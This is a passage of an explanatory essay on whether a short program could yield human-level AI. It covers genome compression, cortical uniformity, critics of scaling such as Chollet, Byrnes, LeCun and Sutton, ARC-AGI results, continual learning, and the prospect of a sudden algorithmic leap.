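On the video game BeamRider, the starting performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

On the photographs, the compressed networks started out better than a random network but didn't learn faster. Results on new tasks were mixed. A network compressed on the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that inherited all the original weights, but one compressed on digits learned to recognize clothing somewhat more slowly than a random network.

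Others have extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the small network specifies a range of likely values for each weight and one is then picked at random, which is closer to how development works. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used a small network to generate the connections between identical modules in a recurrent network. The task was to say whether the last few bits of a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. When the connections were trained directly, the number of trainable parameters needed grew in proportion to the number of bits to remember. When the connections were generated, it hardly grew.

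These experiments make it more believable that a short description can build a large, working network. The tasks are tiny, though, and the compression is hundreds of times weaker than what the human genome would need. The researchers also found each short description by training a large network, so the description is more like a compressed set of weights than like Karpathy's file.

The same may be true of the genome. Zador suggests that what engineers call training corresponds to evolution as much as to learning within a lifetime. If so, part of the 62 megabytes acts as a training program and part is the compressed result of a very long training run. We can then infer little from the genome's total size about how short the training program alone could be.

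### One cortex or many organs

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of a human brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. In his view, the visual cortex and the auditory cortex do essentially the same operation, and one handles sight and the other hearing because of what each is connected to. If he is right, much of the recipe for intelligence could be a description of one circuit and an instruction to repeat it.

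The most famous supporting evidence comes from ferrets. In April 2000 Mriganka Sur's group reported in *Nature* on ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery used in such experiments. Soon after the animal's birth, researchers damage an area of the midbrain where fibres from the eyes normally end. They also cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals on to the auditory cortex.

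In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles sit close together, forming a map. The rewired auditory cortex also developed these neurons and a map, though the map was less orderly. In a companion experiment, the group trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognized lights as lights when they had to rely mainly on the rewired route, but lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex.

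Makin and Krakauer, in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), accept that the rewired cortex drove the behaviour but draw a modest conclusion from this. Detecting a light doesn't require neurons tuned to angles, so the behaviour doesn't show that the ferrets used their new map. The cortex may simply have applied a generic operation, detecting a signal, to a new input. The auditory thalamus also kept its normal arrangement of cells, according to the review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*. The surgery was done on newborn animals and swapped one sense for another, which is weak evidence that the same circuit handles vision, grammar and planning.

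There is plenty of evidence for specialization too. People who lose the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex, have permanent trouble recognizing faces, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces the first time they see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that newly hatched turtles head for the sea and that mice react to a looming shape as if it were a predator. The brain also has many structures outside the neocortex with quite different circuits.

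A specialized brain region can acquire its knowledge through learning. Zador thinks the face area provides inborn scaffolding, and that each person then learns particular faces. Reading is a clearer case, because practised readers use much the same patch of cortex to recognize written words, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a region to have evolved for it. People also learn algebra and rocket engineering, though nothing in our ancestors' lives closely resembled them. So people must have some fairly general learning method, probably with a good deal of inborn guidance about what to learn first.

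### Older expectations

Alan Turing expected machine intelligence to come from learning. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he guessed that about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough for a machine to pass as human in a short written conversation. At his own pace of a thousand bits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much. He therefore proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

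Later events support Turing's plan better than his view of children. Nobody wrote a chatbot's knowledge by hand, and the mechanism that learned it is small. But children's brains aren't blank sheets. Turing also assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, whereas language models need vastly more language than a child does.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took nearly the opposite view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions, each with its own architecture. Nielsen answers that different parts can still follow from common principles, just as comets and planets obey the same law of gravity.

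One training method now produces translation, programming and mathematics, which is evidence against Minsky's view if he meant that someone has to design each ability separately. Language models support his view if he meant that a mind contains many different mechanisms, since a large network probably has thousands of them, including induction heads. Training produced these mechanisms, so the recipe can be simple even if the resulting mind is complex.

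Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a related debate in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing against itself, used one network where earlier versions had two, and beat all of them. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a few simple ideas can take a system past human ability very quickly. Hanson, who had long expected progress to depend on accumulating many tools and much knowledge, replied that a simple system that masters one game is weak evidence about intelligence across many tasks.

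Hanson was right about the evidence available then, since Go is as simple an environment as chess. Language models have since used one network to do what he expected would take many separate tools, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But they got most of their breadth from a vast amount of human writing, so Hanson was largely right to stress accumulated knowledge.

Nielsen likes the idea of a simple algorithm for intelligence and thinks researchers should act as if there were one. But he doubts that anyone will ever find a really short program, "anywhere up to a thousand lines of code", that implements AI, by which he means a match for human thinking. A slow version of today's training methods would fit in about 500 lines, and what it can produce would have surprised most people in 2015. That doesn't refute him, because people still dispute whether its products match human thinking, and because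 the 500 lines do nothing without data. If such a program does produce a system that everyone accepts as human-level, his prediction will have failed, unless we count the weights, rather than the training code, as implementing the intelligence.

### Which claim the brain supports

The brain is better evidence for claim D than the mathematics of ideal agents, because it works with resources that exist. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts and needs a couple of decades of experience. It probably inherits tens of megabytes of information at most, unless chemistry contributes much more than seems likely. A program of that size would be short by the standards of commercial software, though not by Karpathy's.

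The genome argument gives much less support to claim C, that scaling the transformer further would reach human level. It weakens one reason for rejecting C, the feeling that intelligence must take an enormous amount of design. But it doesn't single out the transformer among programs of similar length, and no part of the genome is known to specify anything like one. The researcher Steven Byrnes also thinks the core of the brain's learning method is fairly simple, but he believes the method works differently from a language model's. So someone can accept the genome argument's numbers and still expect the transformer to fall short of human level.

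## Why do some researchers think scaling this program will not be enough?

Byrnes is one of several well-known researchers who reject claim C, that scaling the transformer further would reach human-level intelligence. Some of them expect the right program to be short but different from the transformer, which would make claim D true. Others think an intelligent system needs more built-in structure than today's programs have.

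### A different short program

Y Combinator's podcast interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) has a chapter called "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" Chollet thinks it could, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary that may not match his exact words. The 10,000 lines don't include the large store of knowledge that the code would work on. A slow version of today's training methods would need only about a twentieth as many lines, so Chollet's objection isn't that the transformer is too simple.

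His company, Ndea, wants to replace networks of weights with short symbolic programs. Take the numbers 2, 5, 10, 17 and 26. A neural network could adjust thousands of weights until its outputs came close to these, and still be far off on the thousandth number. The formula $n^2+1$ fits exactly, takes a few symbols and also gets the thousandth number right. Ndea looks for the program $P$ that minimizes

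$$\ell(P) + \ell(\text{data}\mid P)$$

which is the length of the program plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained.

The hard part is finding $P$. Gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects, but replacing the 2 in $n^2+1$ with another $n$ turns the sequence into 2, 5, 28, 257 and so on. Trying every formula soon becomes impractical, since an alphabet of 20 symbols allows about ten trillion strings of length ten. Ndea is working on a substitute for gradient descent called symbolic descent. According to Summify, Chollet puts its chance of success at only about 10–15%. Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, also mentions "intuitive pattern recognition", so neural networks would probably still guide the search.

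Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. He thinks language models lack it and companies make up for that with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. Groups of people can start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no other intelligence stepping in to keep them on track. In 2025 he gave this as an example of something he expects language models never to do, however far developers scale or extend them.

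Sutton told Patel in a September 2025 interview that language models learn what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He wants a system that acts, sees the results and keeps learning for as long as it runs. He suspects that language models' reliance on human text is another case of building in human knowledge, which *The Bitter Lesson* warned against. If so, he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

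Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is close to this camp. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers than before. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but doubted it would transform everything. His main complaint is that models generalize far worse than people do. He believes people learn by some principle that machines could also use, but he hasn't said what it is or how long a program that used it would be.

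Karpathy is harder to classify. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, because models still lack lasting memory and several other abilities. But he also guessed that the leading systems in ten years would still be large neural networks trained by gradient descent. If the changes he expects count as minor, he is a cautious supporter of claim C. He would like researchers to remove much of what models have memorized and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion weights. This resembles Chollet's short program with a separate knowledge base, except that training would produce Karpathy's core.

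### More built-in structure

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. His latest example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code leaked. Marcus writes in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that a block of rule-based code with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points is at the centre of the agent. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it combines neural and symbolic methods, not because of scaling.

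The code alone doesn't support that conclusion. mini-swe-agent has only about 100 lines and also turns a strong model into a capable programmer, so most of the skill probably comes from the model. To measure what the 3,167 lines add, someone would have to run the same model with each program. Marcus also counts running ordinary code as symbolic AI. Agents do depend on compilers and calculators, but human programmers depend on them too.

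Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that it has raised $1.03 billion. LeCun calls Silicon Valley "LLM-pilled". His company is building world models, which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the consequences of actions.

Predicting video is harder than predicting text because most of the detail is unpredictable. No model can say how every leaf on a tree will move, and one that tries to predict every pixel will waste much of its effort on leaves. LeCun's approach is to predict a summary of the next frame instead. If $E$ is a network that summarizes a frame $x$, and $P$ is a network that predicts the next summary given an action $a$, the loss is

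$$\big\lVert P\big(E(x_t),\,a_t\big) - E(x_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

A network could get a loss of zero by giving every frame the same summary, so training needs an extra rule that keeps the summaries different. Once the model works, a planner can try out sequences of actions in it and choose the one with the best predicted result.

In 2022 LeCun outlined a system with six parts, including a world model, a short-term memory and a part that rates how bad a situation is. That is more structure than a transformer has, but most of the parts would be trained networks, so a slow version might also fit in a few hundred lines of code. LeCun could therefore belong to the first camp.

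Some of LeCun's earlier predictions have failed. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2023 he argued that a language model must go wrong in long answers, because each token has some chance $e$ of being a mistake and the chance of avoiding all mistakes is

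$$(1-e)^n$$

for $n$ tokens. With $e = 0.1\%$ and 10,000 tokens, that is about one in 22,000. Models now write chains of thought that long and often reach the right answer. The formula assumes that a mistake can't be undone, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to recheck its steps.

More recently, in June 2026, LeCun said that very powerful AI, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", won't exist next year. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he was 90% sure it would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years.

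### A child's hundred million words

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate behind the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than that much text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words, about 250,000 times as many. Critics see this gap in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, as a sign that the transformer learns in the wrong way. Sutskever gives the example of a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice.

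The BabyLM results show that the gap is much smaller for grammar. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the cats near the door sleep" than to "the cats near the door sleeps". In 2023 the winning entries, which were modified transformers, scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. So a transformer can learn a great deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked, and in 2024 the organizers found that scores rose strongly with compute. They have since limited the number of passes. Passing grammar tests also requires much less ability than talking like a 13-year-old.

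Counting words leaves out everything a child sees. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek's training text is about 130 terabytes, so by this count the child and the model have taken in similar amounts of raw data. LeCun uses such figures to argue that text is too limited a source, but they also weaken the claim that children learn from very little data. Sight can't fully explain how children learn from so few words, though, because children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. Adding images hasn't easily improved models either. In 2024, no BabyLM entry trained on both text and images beat the organizers' baselines.

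Another reply is that larger networks need less text. We can use Hoffmann's constants to calculate how much text each size of network needs to reach a loss of 2.2.

| Weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 70 billion | 45 billion |
| Unlimited | 24 billion |

The 70-billion-weight network reaches the same performance with about a thirty-sixth of the text. But by this formula, even an infinitely large network would need nearly two hundred times as much language as a child hears, at least if it reads everything only once.

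Amodei told Patel that the gap is a puzzle but probably doesn't matter. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, because a network starts with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to suitable inputs and outputs. But a genome probably holds only some tens of megabytes of useful information, so evolution can't have passed on anything like the contents of trillions of tokens. It may instead have supplied a better way of learning, which is what the critics say the transformer lacks.

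Patel also suggested to Amodei that Sutton might object that a system with the core of human learning shouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill. He expects more varied tasks to help reinforcement learning generalize, as more varied text helped GPT-2 generalize.

If the critics are right, developers should have to keep building new training material for each new kind of work, and so far they do. DeepSeek, for example, credits V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to generating tasks and environments automatically. But OpenAI's pre-training loss fell faster in 2026 than before, though one might have expected progress to slow as good text ran short.

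### Learning that lasts

Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model can use whatever is in its prompt, but its weights don't change during a conversation. People, however, keep learning on the job. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He rated language models seven out of ten at picking clips from a transcript, but said he couldn't coach them to improve as he could an employee.

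The obvious fix is to keep training the model on each new experience, but this tends to damage what it already knows. For example, suppose a network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has learned to answer 2 for the input $(1, 1)$, with both weights equal to 1. If we then train it to answer 3 for the input $(1, 0)$, the second weight is multiplied by 0, so its gradient is zero and only the first weight changes, from 1 to 3. The network now gives the right answer for the new input but outputs 4 for the old one. Training on both examples together would lead to the weights $3$ and $-1$, which get both right, but this method requires storing old examples and training on them again.

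Researchers have found ways to reduce this forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large table of memory entries, and for each new fact changed only the entries that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Learning new facts this way lowered the model's score on an older set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training on the same facts.

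*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, uses a model as its own teacher. One copy gets a worked example in its prompt. A second copy writes an answer without the example, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the first. The model gradually learns to do without the example what it could already do with it. It learned new skills better than it did with ordinary training on examples, and forgot less. The results are promising, but they cover only a few tasks at a time, much less than an employee learns in a year.

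The other approach is to leave the weights alone and make the prompt longer. Amodei describes learning from the prompt as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. He notes that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Six months of full-time reading would be around 15 million words, or 20 million tokens. A network of GPT-3's shape would need 94 terabytes to store the keys and values for that many tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 890 bytes per token, would need about 18 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. Storage is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but that doesn't show that a model can make good use of 20 million compressed tokens. Patel points out that users report worse results with very long prompts. Amodei attributes this to the difference between the length a model trains on and the length it handles later, and calls it an engineering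 problem.

Models also have far more storage for each token in the prompt than for each token in the training data. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so at 16 bits per weight it has about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. Each token in its prompt gets about 320 kilobytes of keys and values, roughly 35 million times as much. This helps explain why models recall a document in the prompt much better than one from their training data. It also shows how much a network has to discard to turn experience into lasting knowledge.

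Amodei argues that coding agents have done well without lasting memory, since reading a codebase into the prompt replaces months of getting to know it. Patel replies that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is written down. Both points seem right, but a lack of lasting memory doesn't explain every failure. In OpenAI's October figures, agents succeeded at only about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is short enough to fit in a new employee's first day.

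Critics predict that models without lasting learning can't replace employees in most jobs, and so far this has held. Amodei thinks models might get most of the way there without it, and that there is a good chance the problem will be solved within a year or two of February 2026, a period that hasn't ended yet.

### Can an imitator surpass its source?

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. Byrnes and Sutton both argue that this limits the model to roughly what people already know. For example, a model that perfectly imitated mediocre chess players would play mediocre chess.

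The argument is weaker than it looks, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write "2,021 is the product of 43 and 47" after multiplying the two numbers, but a model has to factor 2,021 to predict how the sentence ends. In principle, then, the loss rewards skills that the writers didn't need.

A model trained to imitate people can also make fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of weak players find the best move and the rest make six different blunders, 10% each. A perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, but with the temperature (the setting from Karpathy's file) very low, it plays that move every time. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and at a low temperature it played at a level of about 1,500. This works only when people's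 mistakes differ, because the model repeats any mistake that most of them make.

These effects might lift a model above its average source, but making new discoveries is a harder test. In October 2025, people at OpenAI made an early claim of such discoveries, announcing that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Finding them was useful, but it is not evidence that a model can go beyond human knowledge.

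A better case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. The proof passed a check in Lean, so its logic is sound. The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous. There are still reasons for caution, because the original wording of the problem was ambiguous, the method resembles earlier work on related questions, and few people had probably tried seriously to solve it.

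A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would end the argument as far as mathematics is concerned. Claude and Levent Alpoge reportedly have one, but other mathematicians still need to confirm it. Even if they do, a proof by an expert working with a machine is weaker evidence about what the machine can do alone.

Language models have produced correct mathematics that nobody had written down, so the simple prediction that they never would has failed. But these models weren't trained only to imitate, because reinforcement learning had also rewarded them for right answers. This partly supports Sutton, who says systems should learn from the results of their own actions. It counts somewhat against Byrnes, who expects language models to fall short even with such training. No model has passed his test of the billion-dollar company, which has no set of correct answers to check against.

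Amodei told Patel that his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" also concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But he is almost sure that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to them, because he already sees it happening.

### Three versions of a test for novelty

Chollet thinks practice can produce skill without intelligence, so in 2019 he published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, of unfamiliar problems. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule, such as "fill each closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The problems assume only very basic ideas, including objects, counting and symmetry.

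| Version | Released | Best language model at first | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | about 0.5% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

For years, scaling hardly helped. GPT-4o, a far stronger model than GPT-3, still scored only about 5% on the first version of the test in 2024. That June, Patel asked Chollet why the best model wouldn't master the test within a year. Chollet said he was sceptical, but that the question had to be settled by experiment. *François Chollet on why LLMs won’t scale to AGI* summarizes a talk from that August in which he argued that language models couldn't scale to AGI and that much of their apparent progress came from brittle fixes.

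Four months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on part of the public problem set, but not on the hidden test problems. Chollet accepted that o3 was doing more than memorizing. In a January 2025 passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence.

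Chollet was right that bigger pre-training runs alone weren't solving these problems, but wrong if he expected language models to keep failing at them. o3 used reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, and could try out different rules before answering. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) claims that pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he also argues that simply enlarging models has run its course, and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. This position is narrower than saying language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and it is compatible with a version of claim C that counts reinforcement learning as a minor change.

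ARC-AGI-2 used the same kind of grids with harder rules, and models caught up in less than a year. According to Summify, Chollet's explanation is that developers trained models in loops on problems whose solutions a program can check. He thinks this training makes models more useful but not necessarily more intelligent.

Case and Danger's program AlexNot also solves some of these problems, but without a neural network. It searches for short programs that turn one grid into the other, much as Chollet recommends. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 problems, at $0.000035 per problem. Combined with the neural network that won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The cost is strikingly low, but the score is far below Gemini's, and AlexNot relies on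 pattern-matchers that people designed with such puzzles in mind.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets $(10/100)^2 = 1\%$ for that level. An early score of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that a model failed 99.5% of the levels. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July 2026, and Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came in September.

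The difference between those two comes from the software around the model, called the harness, which calls the model repeatedly during a game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps from earlier calls, and it preserves Astra's reasoning state between calls. Without that preserved reasoning, a model that works out on move 12 that red blocks open doors may have to infer the rule again on move 13 from the record of moves, and may waste actions testing it.

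The 62.7% score is comparable with other models' scores, because those models were tested with the same harness. The 99.9% score better reflects what Astra can do when it keeps its own train of thought, as a person playing the game does. The model was the same in both runs, so changing the surrounding code raised the score by 37 percentage points. Short-term memory was evidently a large part of what had been missing, and adding it didn't require a new architecture.

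Chollet's general prediction has therefore forecast scores poorly. Developers mastered each version of his benchmark sooner than the last, using systems descended from the transformer. But he never claimed that mastering one version would amount to AGI. Summify reports that he expects AGI around 2030, at about the time of the sixth or seventh version. Learning a job also differs from learning the benchmark's games, which are tiny worlds where goals are clear and mistakes do little harm.

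### Could a better program arrive suddenly?

If Byrnes is right, the program for human-level intelligence is fairly short, nobody has found it, and chips are already more than fast enough to run it. He concludes that a small group could go from unimpressive results to a system beyond human ability very quickly. The group wouldn't have to wait for new data centres, and its system could learn each new job the way a person does, without a separate training project. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to run the system, and even to train it.

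That guess is extreme, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A common estimate puts the brain's computing at about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Over 18 years that makes

$$10^{15}\times5.7\times10^{8} = 5.7\times10^{23}$$

operations, about twice GPT-3's training compute. At nanochat's speed and three dollars per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $1.2 million, which many small companies could afford several times over. Memory is a better objection to the gaming card. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and at one byte each they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times what such a card holds. Byrnes would have to show that most of those synapses are unnecessary, or that a computer can do the same job with far fewer numbers.

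The usual reply, which the researcher Paul Christiano made in debates with Yudkowsky, is that before anyone had the complete algorithm, someone would have a partial one that was worse but still worth money. Large companies would copy and improve it, so it would already be an industry by the time it reached human level. Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps are rare where large profits are possible, but he points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which could have come many years earlier. He also notes that existing theories of the cortex have produced only toy simulations. An algorithm's early versions will look like failures if it needs all its parts before it does anything useful.

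The history of the transformer fits Christiano's account fairly well. A small group invented it, but its first result was a gain of two points in translation, and getting to GPT-3 took three more years and a great deal of money. Possible early versions of a different program have also appeared in public. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published *Less is More*, which describes a network with only 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer. After training on ARC-style puzzles, the network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several large language models of the time. Like AlexNot, it solves puzzles but can't hold a conversation, so it isn't obvious that either will lead to general intelligence.

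Byrnes's scenario also requires the better program to show its advantage at small scale, since otherwise a small group couldn't tell that it had found one. Small experiments are cheap, and thousands of researchers run them. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. If the next program's advantage does too, the companies with the largest data centres would be the first to see what it can do.
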